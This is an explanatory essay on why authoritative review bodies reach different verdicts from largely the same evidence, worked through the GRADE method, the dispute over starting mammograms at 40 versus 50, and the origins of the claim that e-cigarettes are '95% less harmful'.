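# When authoritative reviews of the same evidence disagree, and what an AI system should report

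## How a review body gets from studies to a verdict

A review body is an organisation that assesses the research on a question by a stated method and publishes its conclusions. Government task forces, medical societies and commissioned inquiries do this. Doctors rely on these conclusions because they don't have time to read the trials behind every choice, and patients rely on them through their doctors. Sometimes several bodies read largely the same studies and publish different verdicts.

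Competent bodies have disagreed about whether a 42-year-old woman should have a mammogram, with some advising routine screening from 40 and others from 50. There are similar splits over e-cigarettes and over medical treatment for minors with gender dysphoria. Occasionally a split is due to a mistake, but getting from studies to a verdict takes many judgments, and careful people can make any of them differently. Oxman, Glasziou and Williams (2008), in *What should clinicians do when faced with conflicting recommendations?*, say that usually only one or two of these judgments account for a given disagreement. Finding out which ones means following the steps from the studies to the verdict.

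Most bodies use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) for the later steps, and more than 100 groups have adopted it.

### The question and the studies

A panel starts by writing down its question in four parts: the population, the option, the comparator (what the option is compared with) and the outcomes that matter. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) treats this question as the basis for every later step. For the 42-year-old woman, the population might be women in their forties at average risk, the option a mammogram every two years, the comparator no screening before 50, and the outcomes deaths from breast cancer, false alarms and unnecessary treatment. A panel that compares yearly with two-yearly mammograms is asking a different question, so its answer may differ.

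Panels also choose whose point of view to take, often without saying so. In *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks*, Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues (2016) consider whether patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, should switch from warfarin, the old blood thinner, to a newer one called dabigatran. A panel deciding for a whole health system has to consider that dabigatran would cost an estimated €30 million a year more for 66,000 patients. A panel deciding for one well-insured patient can ignore most of that cost and will focus instead on warfarin's dietary restrictions and frequent blood tests. The first panel might restrict dabigatran and the second recommend it. An organisation's remit usually determines which point of view its panel takes. A national agency such as Britain's NICE has a health budget to manage, while a professional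 society may be writing for individual doctors and patients.

Next, reviewers conducting a systematic review look for every study on the question, using a method they fixed in advance, and appraise and summarise what they find. In setting that method they choose, for example, which study designs to admit, which databases to search and whether to look beyond the journals. *How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews?* cites a count by Bolland and colleagues, who found 24 systematic reviews of vitamin D for preventing fractures. Many had conflicting results because the review teams had used different methods and included different studies.

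Reviews that include the same studies can still reach different results. *Effectiveness of stop smoking interventions among adults*, a plan for a review of existing reviews, lists sources of disagreement that include taking figures from different follow-up points in the same trial, defining an outcome differently and combining the numbers with different statistical methods.

Pooling merges the studies' results into one estimate, usually an average that gives more weight to the more precise studies. That average is often a relative effect, but a decision requires an absolute one. In the large trial behind the dabigatran case, patients on the new drug had 0.66 times the risk of stroke (or a similar clot elsewhere) of patients on warfarin. With 34 such events per 1,000 warfarin patients over two years, that ratio means about 11 fewer events. Among patients whose risk on warfarin was only 10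 per 1,000, it would mean three or four fewer. Two panels can therefore agree about every trial and still publish different benefits because they are considering patients with different baseline risks.

### How sure the reviewers are

Reviewers using GRADE rate their certainty separately for each outcome, on four levels. The *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline* on low back pain defines these levels by how close the true effect is likely to be to the estimate. High certainty means strong confidence that the two are close. Moderate certainty means they are likely to be similar, low certainty means they may differ substantially, and very low certainty means they probably differ markedly.

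Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Other designs start at low. Reviewers then move the rating, and *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists the permitted reasons. Five of them lower it:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- imprecision, usually because too few people had the outcome
- inconsistency between studies
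- indirectness, where the patients or treatments differ from those in the question
- publication bias, where unwelcome results never reached print

Reviewers using GRADE can raise a rating if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have made it look smaller than it is. The Endocrine Society (2026), the professional body of hormone specialists, told the US agency that runs Medicare that GRADE classifies evidence by the type of study design. That correctly describes how the starting rating is set but omits the later adjustments.

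Trained people rate certainty fairly consistently. *Comparison of the Informed Health Choices Key Concepts Framework to other frameworks* cites an agreement study in which GRADE training made ratings more reliable than intuition, and two raters were enough for a reliable rating. Reviewers can still disagree, partly because they choose different thresholds. Alper, Oettgen and colleagues explain in *Defining certainty of net benefit* that a certainty rating expresses how sure reviewers are that the true effect falls within some range or on one side of some threshold. The plausible range in the dabigatran trial was 6 to 15 fewer strokes per 1,000 patients. That whole range is worthwhile to a panel that sets its threshold at anything above 5, but a panel that wants at least 10 has a reason to lower its certainty rating, because part of the range falls short.

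Panels also have to decide which outcomes are critical, because the overall rating is the lowest rating given to any critical outcome. This rule is hard to apply consistently, even in GRADE's own teaching material. Alonso-Coello and colleagues call the overall certainty in the dabigatran case moderate, yet their evidence table lists heart attack as a critical outcome and rates it low, since fewer than 300 patients had one and the estimate was imprecise. Under a literal reading of the rule, the overall rating should be low. Perhaps the panel thought heart attacks would not change the decision. A second panel that applied the rule literally would publish a lower rating for the same single trial, without either panel having been careless.

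### From findings to a recommendation

The steps so far produce findings, which are statements of what the evidence shows and how sure the reviewers are of it. Recommending what to do also requires a view of what matters and how much.

GRADE's tool for this step is the evidence-to-decision framework, a list of criteria on which a panel records its judgments. For a population-wide decision there are 12. Six concern health: whether the problem is a priority, how large the good effects are, how large the bad effects are, how certain the evidence is, how much people value the outcomes (and how much they differ about it), and whether the good effects outweigh the bad. Three more concern cost, certainty about the cost, and cost-effectiveness. The last three are equity, acceptability and feasibility. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) sorts the criteria by importance. When the decision is for an individual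 patient, the balance of effects, the certainty of the evidence and the patient's values come first. Cost, equity and the other practical matters are secondary, and count most when the decision is for a population.

Careful panels can differ most easily on the values criterion, though there is sometimes evidence about what patients value. Alonso-Coello and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that typical patients care roughly three times as much about avoiding a stroke as about avoiding a major bleed in the gut. That ratio depends on how severe the stroke is. In the same paper's illustrative figures, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1, a severe stroke lowers a person's score by 0.90, a minor stroke by 0.25 and a serious bleed by 0.10, which makes a severe stroke nine times as bad as a bleed and a minor stroke two and a half times as bad. Often nobody has measured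 these weights, so the panel guesses what its patients would say. Patients also vary. Alonso-Coello and colleagues note that women between 40 and 50 might choose differently about mammograms because some mind the harms and the bother more than others do.

After the weighing, the panel chooses a direction (for or against) and a strength. Under Guyatt's rule, a recommendation is strong when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and conditional ("weak" in older papers) when the balance is less clear. A doctor can assume that most informed patients would want a strongly recommended option, but should expect patients to differ over a conditionally recommended one and help each patient work out what they prefer. When certainty is low, the panel normally has to make a conditional recommendation, with some exceptions that become important in youth gender medicine. A recommendation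 can also be conditional when certainty is high. For example, a cancer drug may quite certainly both prolong life and cause serious toxicity, so the decision can still be close.

The dabigatran panel made two conditional recommendations, one for switching patients who took warfarin properly but were not well controlled on it, and one against switching patients who were doing well on it. Reporting only that the panel "recommends dabigatran" or "recommends against dabigatran" would therefore be wrong for one of the two groups.

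The verdict can still change at this late stage. The Saudi back-pain panel settled its judgments by discussion where it could, and otherwise by a vote with a 60% threshold. In a close vote, a few different members could have changed the recommendation. Wording can also affect how strong a recommendation seems. *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging*, which compared COVID-19 guidelines, had to infer the strength of recommendations from their verbs. It classed "should" and "must" as strong and "could", "may" and "advised" as conditional, though many patients would take "advised" as strong.

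### Real conflicts and apparent ones

When two verdicts really conflict, at least one is mistaken, as when one body estimates that screening saves three lives per 1,000 women and another estimates one for the same women over the same period. The conflict is only apparent if both verdicts can be right because the bodies answered different questions or weighted the same outcomes differently. The chest-imaging researchers based their sorting method on this distinction. They checked whether two recommendations matched on population, option, comparator and outcomes, then used the evidence-to-decision criteria to explain any remaining disagreement. Scott and Guyatt, in *Suggestions for improving guideline utility and trustworthiness*, likewise trace differing guidance to two main sources, how a panel read the evidence and which values it applied, and accept that differing recommendations may at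 times be appropriate.

Actual cases tend to mix the two. Oxman and colleagues report that guidelines for sore throat in North America, France and Finland called for a diagnostic test, with treatment depending on the result. Guidelines in England, Scotland, the Netherlands and Belgium called for no test and based the use of penicillin mainly on how bad the symptoms were. The first group's guidelines were based on the view that preventing rheumatic fever, a rare complication, was important enough to justify antibiotics, and the second group's on the view that the fever was too rare to determine treatment. Deciding when the fever is rare enough to ignore is a value judgment, but how rare it is in a given place is a fact, and Australian guidelines vary their advice by setting because the risk is still high in Aboriginal communities.

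Quanstrum and Hayward (2010), in *Lessons from the Mammography Wars*, attribute the whole American dispute over mammograms to values. They define the net benefit of any treatment as the risk without it, times the proportion of that risk the treatment removes, minus the risk of harm from the treatment. The net benefit falls gradually as the starting risk falls, with no natural cutoff. Evidence can show how fast it falls, but the level of risk at which to start recommending treatment is a choice, and they think both camps deceive themselves when they claim that the evidence makes it for them. They seem right about the threshold but too quick to attribute the whole dispute to values, because all three terms in the formula are facts that panels can estimate differently. The formula also subtracts harm from benefit as if both were measured in the same unit, which hides a judgment about how much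 weight to give each.

Suppose a panel is reviewing a screening test that prevents b deaths and leads to h needless operations per 1,000 people. If the panel treats one death as equal to w needless operations, it recommends the test when w × b is greater than h. This simplifies the model in Alper and colleagues, in which a panel multiplies each effect by its importance, adds the results, and checks whether the total is above or below zero. GRADE published the model to stimulate discussion and does not count it as official guidance.

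Suppose both panels accept that the test prevents 3 deaths (b) and leads to 20 needless operations (h). Panel A sets w at 10, so it weighs a benefit of 30 against a harm of 20 and recommends the test. Panel B sets w at 5, so it weighs 15 against 20 and recommends against the test. The panels agree on every fact and differ only in w, the number of needless operations they would accept to prevent one death. Someone who would accept ten should follow Panel A, and someone who would accept only five should follow Panel B.

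Suppose instead that both panels set w at 7 and keep h at 20, but read the trials slightly differently. Panel A still estimates b at 3, gets 21, and recommends the test. Panel B estimates b at 2.8, gets 19.6, and recommends against it. The headlines are the same as before, but this time the conflict is real, because the true number of deaths prevented either is large enough to justify the test or isn't. The conflict comes entirely from a difference of two deaths per 10,000 people, which few trials could detect.

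Alper and colleagues suggest a precaution that would soften the first version of the split. A panel should repeat its calculation across the range of weights that reasonable people hold, and lower its certainty of net benefit if the answer flips within that range. Here the answer flips at a weight of about 6.7, which lies between the two panels' choices, so both would have to admit that the balance is close and would probably issue conditional recommendations. These would lead to much the same conversation in a consultation, even though "conditional for" and "conditional against" look like opposites in a newspaper.

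A disagreement that comes from different weights may not be merely apparent, because panels usually claim that their weights reflect what patients care about, and they can be wrong about that. Oxman and colleagues list "inappropriate valuations of outcomes" among the bad reasons for disagreement, along with conflicts of interest and ignored evidence. Scott and Guyatt suspect that conflicts of interest and the outlook of the panellists' specialties are the main reasons for conflicting advice on prostate and breast screening. If the members of Panel A earn their living from the test, its weight of 10 deserves closer scrutiny, because the arithmetic can't show whether that weight is justified.

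This makes it hard for an AI system to follow a rule that seems modest and sensible, which is to report what the review bodies concluded and how certain they were instead of grading the studies itself. The rule requires a single graded verdict, and for the woman of 42 there are several, from bodies that each went through steps like these. To learn whether they disagree about a fact or a priority, the system would need something like b, h and w from each of them, and the headlines don't include these. It could look for them in the full guidelines, where panels that follow GRADE are supposed to state their values, but then it would be doing a fair amount of the appraisal that the rule was meant to avoid.

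## Mammography: the same trials and different starting ages

Six modelling teams have estimated the effects of starting mammograms at 40 instead of 50, so there are published values for the deaths prevented (b) and the harms caused (h) for the woman of 42. The panels don't state an exchange rate between the two (w), but their advice limits what it could be.

### What the panels advise

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, in *Breast Cancer* (2024), recommends a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 to 74 at average risk. The task force is an independent panel of doctors and researchers whose grades affect what American insurers pay for, and NEJM Clinician reports that this recommendation widened coverage. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine doctors, instead advises mammograms every two years from 50 to 74 in its April 2026 guidance statement,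 *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females*. It advises doctors to discuss risk, preferences and the uncertainty about benefits and harms with women in their forties, and to start mammograms for those who then want them.

Radiologists recommend more screening than either body does. In *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines Are a Step Backward* (2026), the American College of Radiology joined the Society of Breast Imaging in urging yearly mammograms from age 40. The American Cancer Society recommends starting at 45. Its early-detection expert told the Los Angeles Times, in *When should you get a mammogram?*, that the breast cancer rate among women aged 45 to 49 is closer to the rate in the early fifties than in the early forties. At the other end of the range, a 2024 draft from the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, whose work the government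 later suspended, suggested no routine screening for women in their forties.

| Body | Advice for ages 40 to 49, average risk | How often |
|---|---|---|
| American College of Radiology | Routine mammograms | Every year |
| US task force (2024) | Routine mammograms | Every 2 years |
| American Cancer Society | Optional from 40, routine from 45 | Every year |
| American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (October 2024) | Routine mammograms | Every 1 or 2 years |
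| ACP (2026) | Discuss first; mammograms if she wants them | Every 2 years |
| Canadian task force (2024 draft) | Not routine; available to an informed woman who wants them | Every 2 to 3 years |

Headlines about "starting at 50" leave out that all six bodies' guidelines allow a woman of 42 to have a mammogram if she wants one. The guidelines differ over what a doctor should do when a woman has no particular view, and over how often she should come back.

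### A new verdict without new trials

In 2016 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force left the decision about screening women in their forties to each woman and her doctor. In 2024 it recommended screening for all of them, although nobody had published a new trial with an unscreened group in the meantime. The trials that established the benefit of mammograms began enrolling women more than 30 to 40 years ago. The task force commissioned a new systematic review, but that review compared screening schedules and machines. To judge whether screening women in their forties prevents deaths, the panel reused the pooled results from its 2016 recommendation.

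Those results come from nine trials and give a relative risk of 0.92 for women aged 39 to 49, meaning 8% fewer deaths from breast cancer with screening. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, is 0.75 to 1.02, or from a 25% reduction to a 2% increase. The evidence is stronger for older women, with a relative risk of 0.86 (0.68 to 0.97) for women in their fifties and 0.67 (0.54 to 0.83) for women in their sixties.

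Some accounts quote 0.88, with an interval of 0.73 to 1.00, for the same age group. There are no newer trials, so the gap probably comes from differences in the length of follow-up and in which cancers reviewers count (only those found during the screening years, or later ones too), both of which change the pooled results. The two intervals overlap almost entirely, but one includes a small harm and the other stops at no effect, so a reader who treats the edge of an interval as a strict cutoff could call one result unproven and the other borderline.

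The task force also reports that neither the individual trials nor the pooled analysis showed a difference in deaths from all causes. Critics of early screening give this more weight than they should. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 women in a trial die of something during the follow-up, and screening prevents one of those deaths. Researchers would need about 450,000 women in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The lack of a measured effect on all deaths is therefore expected whether or not mammograms save a few women in their forties.

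One of the two reasons the task force gives for the change between 2016 and 2024 is that breast cancer has become more common in this age group. Incidence among women aged 40 to 49 rose by an average of 2.0% a year from 2015 to 2019, or about 8% in total. The task force's own modellers, Trentham-Dietz, Chapman and colleagues (2024), in *Breast Cancer*, cite a slower rise from another source, from 154.1 cases per 100,000 women in 1999 to 160.5 in 2018, or 4% in 19 years. Either rise is too small to explain much of the change by itself. If the deaths prevented increase in proportion to the cancers, 8% more cancers would raise the deaths prevented per 1,000 women from 1.2 to 1.3.

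The other reason is the modelling. Six teams in a network funded by the National Cancer Institute simulated American women born in 1980 and followed them until death under 36 screening schedules. The teams used the same data on incidence, mammogram accuracy and treatment, but made different assumptions about how early detection helps. In two models, a woman benefits only if screening catches her cancer at an earlier stage. Three others also allow a benefit from catching it earlier within the same stage, and the last assumes that women whose cancers are found by screening have an advantage at every stage. No observation can settle which assumption is right, because that would require knowing how a treated cancer would have developed if left alone.

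Trentham-Dietz and colleagues say that the balance for starting at 40 or 45 has "modestly improved" since their 2016 analysis. Besides incidence, they credit newer 3D mammography, which produces fewer false alarms. They also now use data on the treatment patients actually get, instead of assuming that every patient gets the best treatment, and say that earlier screening makes up for some of the shortfall.

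Critics of the draft questioned the evidence for including women in their forties. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force replied that it uses modelling to add to trial evidence where trials have shown a benefit, as they have for breast screening. Three Swedish trials together found a 15% reduction in breast cancer deaths among women aged 40 to 74, but the evidence for women in their forties alone is weaker. The Task Force trusted the models less for older women. In the models, continuing screening to 79 prevented another 0.8 deaths per 1,000, but no trial had enrolled women of 75 or older, and an analysis of Medicare records designed to imitate a trial found no benefit at those ages. The Task Force called the evidence for that group insufficient. It had a fair reason to treat the two groups differently, since there was data against the models at 75 but not at 40. Even so, this means that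 the decision about a woman of 42 depends heavily on the models.

### What starting at 40 buys

Trentham-Dietz and colleagues compare 3D mammograms every two years from age 40 to 74 with the same schedule from 50 to 74. Per 1,000 women over their lifetimes, starting at 40 adds about 4,900 mammograms and prevents 1.3 more deaths from breast cancer. It also leads to 503 more false positives (recalls for more imaging in women who turn out not to have cancer), 65 more benign biopsies and 2 more cases of overdiagnosis, which is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death.

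The modellers got the figure of 1.3 by calculating, within each of the six models, how many more deaths are prevented by starting at 40 than at 50, then taking the median of those differences. Subtracting the median for a start at 50 (6.7 deaths prevented) from the median for a start at 40 (8.2) gives 1.5. The results differ because the models in the middle for one schedule needn't be in the middle for the other. The modellers' method is better here because the question is how much a woman gains by starting earlier under any given model.

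For each death prevented, there are about 390 false positives (503 divided by 1.3), 50 benign biopsies, and one or two overdiagnosed cancers. Each team's own figures give a wide range for these ratios.

| Modelling team | Extra deaths prevented | Extra false positives | Extra benign biopsies | Extra overdiagnosed cases | False positives per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown and Einstein | 3.2 | 504 | 66 | 0 | 160 |
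| MD Anderson | 1.5 | 493 | 62 | 3 | 330 |
| Dana-Farber | 1.4 | 506 | 66 | 1 | 360 |
| Erasmus | 1.3 | 502 | 65 | 2 | 390 |
| Stanford | 1.2 | 505 | 66 | not available | 420 |
| Wisconsin and Harvard | 0.9 | 499 | 65 | 4 | 550 |

The teams agree almost exactly about false alarms, which clinics can count. Their estimates of deaths differ by a factor of more than three, and they disagree about whether starting at 40 causes any extra overdiagnosis. The model that is most optimistic about deaths is also the most optimistic about overdiagnosis, and another model is the most pessimistic about both. So the choice of model matters more than a reader would infer from the ratio of false positives.

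False positives are counted as events, so one woman can have several. The full schedule starting at age 40 produces 1,376 per 1,000 women. There is about one extra biopsy for every eight extra false positives, and most of the rest end with more imaging and some worry. The average gain in life is about 15 days per woman, but one or two women in 1,000 gain decades and the others gain nothing.

The balance of benefits and harms also worsens gradually as the starting age falls, as Quanstrum and Hayward would predict, with no sharp change at 40, 50 or the American Cancer Society's 45. Moving the start from 50 to 45 prevents about 0.8 more deaths per 1,000 women and leads to 28 more benign biopsies. Moving it from 45 to 40 prevents about 0.7 more deaths and leads to 37 more biopsies. These figures are rough because they come from subtracting medians.

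Starting at 40 has a better balance of benefits and harms for Black women. Four of the teams modelled them separately and found 1.8 extra deaths prevented per 1,000, with roughly 240 false positives for each extra death prevented. Black women in the United States are about 40% more likely than white women to die of breast cancer, and the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force emphasized this in its reasoning. Some commenters objected that the gap comes mainly from delayed and worse treatment, which a mammogram at 40 doesn't fix. The modelling partly supports them. Starting everyone at 40 helps Black women more in absolute terms but leaves the relative gap about the same. If all women follow the same schedule, breast cancer mortality among Black women stays more than 40% above that of women overall.

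The modellers' median of 1.3 deaths prevented per 1,000 women is higher than a rough estimate based on the trials. At 160 cases per 100,000 women a year, about 16 in 1,000 women get breast cancer during their forties. If a quarter of them would eventually die of it without screening, that makes four deaths. The trials' central estimate of an 8% reduction would prevent about 0.3 of those deaths, and the favourable end of the interval would prevent one.

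The models could still be right, because they assume that every woman attends every screening, whereas some women in the trials never attended, and machines and treatments have changed since the 1980s. But the models' estimate is towards the optimistic end of the range consistent with the trials, so a panel that relies mainly on the trials will estimate a smaller b.

### How ACP and Canada got a different answer

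ACP based its guidance on five good, recent guidelines from national bodies rather than pooling the trials again. AuntMinnie's *New ACP breast screening guidelines address supplemental imaging* lists them as those of the US task force, the American obstetricians, the European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer and a group of three Brazilian societies, plus the Canadian draft. ACP excluded the radiologists' evidence review, saying it didn't meet the criteria for a systematic review. It left out other guidelines because they hadn't been updated recently, according to Stieber (2026), in *Doctor group updates guidance on breast cancer screening*. At least two of the five it used recommend or offer mammograms from 40, so its choice of sources did not determine its answer.

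The reason the American College of Physicians (ACP) gives in *New guidance from ACP says all average-risk females aged 50-74 should undergo* (2026) is that the harms in this age group "may outweigh the uncertain benefits". The harms it lists include false positives and the distress they cause, overdiagnosis, overtreatment and radiation. Carolyn Crandall, who chaired the work, told the Los Angeles Times that ACP does not deny a benefit in the forties but sees "a narrower balance" there. Amir Qaseem, ACP's chief scientific officer, told Swift, in *ACP Updates Guidance on Breast Cancer Screening for Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Women*, that screening in the forties brings a small absolute reduction in deaths and no difference in advanced cancers. Mammograms are supposed to work by catching cancers before they become advanced, so if they don't do that in the forties, a panel has less reason to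 believe the models' figure for deaths.

Qaseem calls the reduction in deaths small. The US task force concluded that screening in the forties has a moderate benefit, and it calls the harms of screening from 40 to 74 small. Neither body seems to dispute the other's numbers very much, and much of their disagreement is over how to describe the size of the benefits and harms.

One of ACP's numbers makes the harms look worse than they would be under its own advice. ACP says women who have yearly mammograms for ten years face a 50% to 60% chance of a false positive. But it recommends mammograms every two years, as does the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force. On that schedule, the chance is about 36% with 3D mammography and 38% with the older digital kind, in data the task force cites. The chance of an unnecessary biopsy is under 7%.

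Differences in the populations covered explain little of the disagreement. Both bodies exclude women with a previous breast cancer or high-risk lesion, a known high-risk mutation or past radiation to the chest. The task force includes women with dense breasts or a mother or sister who had the disease, and ACP's definition of average risk doesn't rule them out unless the family has a recognised cancer syndrome. A small difference is that the task force leaves cost out of its assessment, while ACP says that screening advice should take it into account.

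Canada offers a closer test of how judgment affects recommendations, because its task force adapted the American draft review and so started from much the same summary of the studies. It also considered modelling, observational studies and a separate review of what women value. It suggested not screening women in their forties unless they ask. Both panels used models, so a difference in trust in simulation doesn't fully explain their disagreement. The Canadian panel gave the evidence on preferences an explicit role, while the American panel explained its recommendation in terms of deaths, false positives, overdiagnosis and incidence.

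Evidence about preferences should matter a lot here because it is the closest thing to a measurement of w. ACP has publicised a survey under the title *Survey finds women in their 40s may choose to delay mammography*, which reports that women may make this choice after being told the benefits and harms. That supports offering a conversation, but a panel deciding between that and a routine invitation needs to know how many women would delay. A routine invitation that women can refuse seems fine if one informed woman in ten would delay, but presumptuous if half would. Mara Schonberg, a Harvard internist who studies these decisions, complained to Swift of a "paternalistic attitude" among societies that want every woman screened yearly from 40.

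### The radiologists' objections

The American College of Radiology responded to ACP's guidance the day it came out and asked ACP to defer to breast cancer specialists. It had already told the US task force that the task force's 2024 recommendation did "not go far enough", as Imaging Technology News reported. The college also claims that screening only women aged 50 to 74, every other year, could lead to up to 10,000 additional deaths a year in the United States. ACP's proposal is slightly different, because it would also screen any woman in her forties who wants it. The estimate comes from a 2011 paper criticising the task force's advice at the time. Radiologists also used it against an earlier version of ACP's guidance, as AuntMinnie reported in *ACR, SBI rebuff new breast cancer screening guidelines*.

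The newer models allow a rough check. In four of them, 21.1 of every 1,000 women die of breast cancer if all have mammograms every two years from 50 to 74. That falls to 20.0 if they start at 40 (5% lower), and to 18.2 if they also go every year (14% lower than the first figure). About 43,000 American women died of breast cancer in 2023, so this would mean roughly 2,200 and 5,900 fewer deaths a year. Continuing yearly mammograms to 79 would bring the total reduction to about 8,600. The scaling is crude, because women follow a mixture of schedules and often miss appointments. But it suggests that 10,000 is a plausible upper limit for all the changes the radiologists want, and that less than a quarter of that would come from starting earlier.

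The college also says that regular mammography nearly halves the risk of dying from breast cancer. This figure comes from observational studies that compare women who attend screening with women who don't. Women who attend tend to differ in other ways that affect survival, and researchers can only partly adjust for this. Randomised trials avoid this problem. They found reductions of 8% for women in their forties and 15% across the whole age range, but they understate the benefit for a woman who never misses an appointment. The true effect for regular attenders is probably in between. The college adds that the death rate has fallen by 40% since screening became widespread, but the Los Angeles Times attributes the long decline largely to better treatment.

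The college and the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force disagree on the facts about overdiagnosis. The college puts it at 10% of breast cancers or less and calls estimates from modelling inflated. The task force puts it at 11% to 19%, based on the trials best suited to measuring it. Model estimates for screening from 40 to 74 range from 4 to 37 cases per 1,000 women, so nobody should be very confident. The college rejects modelled estimates of overdiagnosis but cites models from the same network for the deaths that yearly screening prevents. It needs to explain why it trusts these models on benefits but not on harms.

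Its argument about false positives is better. It says most are resolved with an extra set of images, the anxiety is brief, and nearly all women who have had one still favour regular screening. ACP says false positives affect quality of life and put women off future mammograms. Both could be right, because a woman can endorse screening in a survey and still skip her next appointment. If a typical false positive means only a bad week, accepting 390 of them to prevent one death is a reasonable trade for many people.

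The radiologists also object that some women lose out when screening depends on a conversation with a doctor. Wendie Berg, a radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Hall (2026), in *Breast Radiologists Say New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines are ‘Many Steps*, that ACP's approach is particularly dangerous for Black, Hispanic and Asian women, who are more likely to be diagnosed young. According to the college, a third of breast cancers in these groups appear before 50. ACP could answer that its doctors are supposed to discuss this kind of risk. Whether busy doctors do so is an empirical question that matters for any panel that makes screening depend on these discussions.

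The college claims that even the task force agrees yearly screening saves the most lives, and in the models it does. Yearly 3D mammograms from 40 to 74 prevent a median of 10.3 deaths per 1,000 women, compared with 8.2 for mammograms every two years. The task force still prefers every two years, because yearly screening leads to about 50% more false positives and 50% more overdiagnosis, and because no randomised trial has compared the two schedules on deaths. The two bodies accept nearly the same estimate but give different advice, which makes this a clear example of a disagreement over how to weigh benefits against harms.

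A recent trial called WISDOM gives some reason to question yearly screening. Laura Esserman's team at the University of California, San Francisco, compared yearly mammograms with a plan based on each woman's genes, health history and breast density in nearly 46,000 women. Under the plan, women at low risk waited until 50, women at average risk were screened every other year, and those at the highest risk had a scan twice a year, alternating mammograms with MRI. The team found that the plan worked as well as yearly screening, according to the Los Angeles Times. Because every woman in the comparison group had yearly screening, the trial can't be used to estimate how many deaths mammograms prevent in the forties. The results suggest that many women can safely have fewer mammograms, and that age alone is a poor way to choose which women those are.

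### Which parts are factual

The main factual disagreement is over b, the number of deaths prevented per 1,000 women. The modellers' median is 1.3, individual models' estimates range from 0.9 to 3.2, and the trial results are consistent with zero. The rate of overdiagnosis, the effect on advanced cancers and the distress caused by false positives are also questions of fact. At least one side is wrong about the rate of overdiagnosis. Better data could in principle settle any of these questions.

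How many false positives a woman would accept to prevent one death depends on her values. If false positives were the only harm, then whichever modelling team is right, a woman who would accept 1,000 should start at 40, and one who would accept only 100 should wait until 50. The modellers' disagreement matters to women whose limit is between about 160 and 550. A woman who doubts the models and takes seriously the possibility that the trials found no benefit would need a higher limit to justify starting at 40.

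What to do for a woman who has no view on screening is also mostly a value judgment. The US task force would book her a mammogram, while ACP would start a conversation with her. The choice depends partly on how informed women decide and whether the conversation takes place, both of which researchers can measure. It also depends on whether it is worse to screen a woman who would have declined or to miss one who would have accepted. An exact value for b would help with that judgment, but the two groups could still disagree, because they already look at roughly the same benefit and ACP calls it small while the task force calls it moderate.

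## E-cigarettes: different comparisons behind different statements of harm

Two public health bodies have published headline statements about e-cigarettes that appear to disagree more than the mammogram guidelines do, although much of what supports those statements is compatible.

In August 2015 Public Health England (PHE), then the national public health agency, announced that e-cigarettes are "around 95% less harmful than smoking". The announcement, *E-cigarettes around 95% less harmful than tobacco estimates landmark review*, presented a review that PHE had commissioned from Ann McNeill of King's College London and Peter Hajek of Queen Mary University of London.

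The World Health Organization (WHO) seems to take the opposite view. WHO's *Tobacco* (2024), a page of questions and answers about e-cigarettes, calls them "harmful to health" and "not safe". In a November position paper, WHO (2025) states that all tobacco and nicotine products "pose health risks, including risk of addiction". The following May, WHO (2026) urged governments to protect young people from these products and accused companies of engineering them to be harder to quit.

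The PHE headline compares vaping with smoking, while the WHO statements mostly compare vaping with using no nicotine. Both could be true, so part of the conflict may be only apparent, but part of it is real. The 95% figure also has problems.

### How twelve experts arrived at the number

The figure goes back to a two-day workshop in London in July 2013. The Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, a British group, chose experts in pharmacology, toxicology, medicine, psychiatry, policy and law. They included David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist at Imperial College London, and Martin Dockrell of the anti-smoking charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH). *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes what they did. MCDA stands for multi-criteria decision analysis, a way of comparing options that differ in many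 respects and have no common measure.

The group picked 12 products, from cigarettes to nicotine patches, and 14 kinds of harm. Seven are harms to the user, such as death, illness, dependence and lost relationships, and seven are harms to other people, such as injury, crime, environmental damage and economic cost. For each kind of harm, the group gave the most harmful product 100 points and scored the others in proportion, with 0 meaning no harm.

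The experts then weighted each of the 14 scales by how big the gap was between the most and least harmful products and how much that gap mattered. They decided, for example, that the gap in economic cost mattered 70% as much as the largest gap in harm to users. A computer program rescaled the weights to add up to 100, with 67 for harms to users and 33 for harms to others. It then multiplied each score by its weight and added up the results.

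A made-up example with two kinds of harm shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose a product scores 2 for illness and 40 for dependence. If illness has 80% of the weight and dependence 20%, the total is 9.6. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the total is 17.2, even though the scores for illness and dependence are the same.

Cigarettes scored 99.6, small cigars 67 (64 in the paper's abstract), water pipes 14, snus (a Swedish oral tobacco) 5, e-cigarettes 4, and nicotine patches, sprays and gum about 2.

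An overall score of 4 would make e-cigarettes 96% less harmful than cigarettes. *E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2016) later explained that PHE used only the scores for harm to users. Nearly all of the 4 points come from harm to users, for which cigarettes score about 67. Dividing 4 by 67 gives 6%, and rounding could account for the difference from PHE's 5%. Leaving out harms to others was sensible, because some of those scores depend on how many people use a product. E-cigarettes would have scored low on them in 2013 partly because they were still fairly rare.

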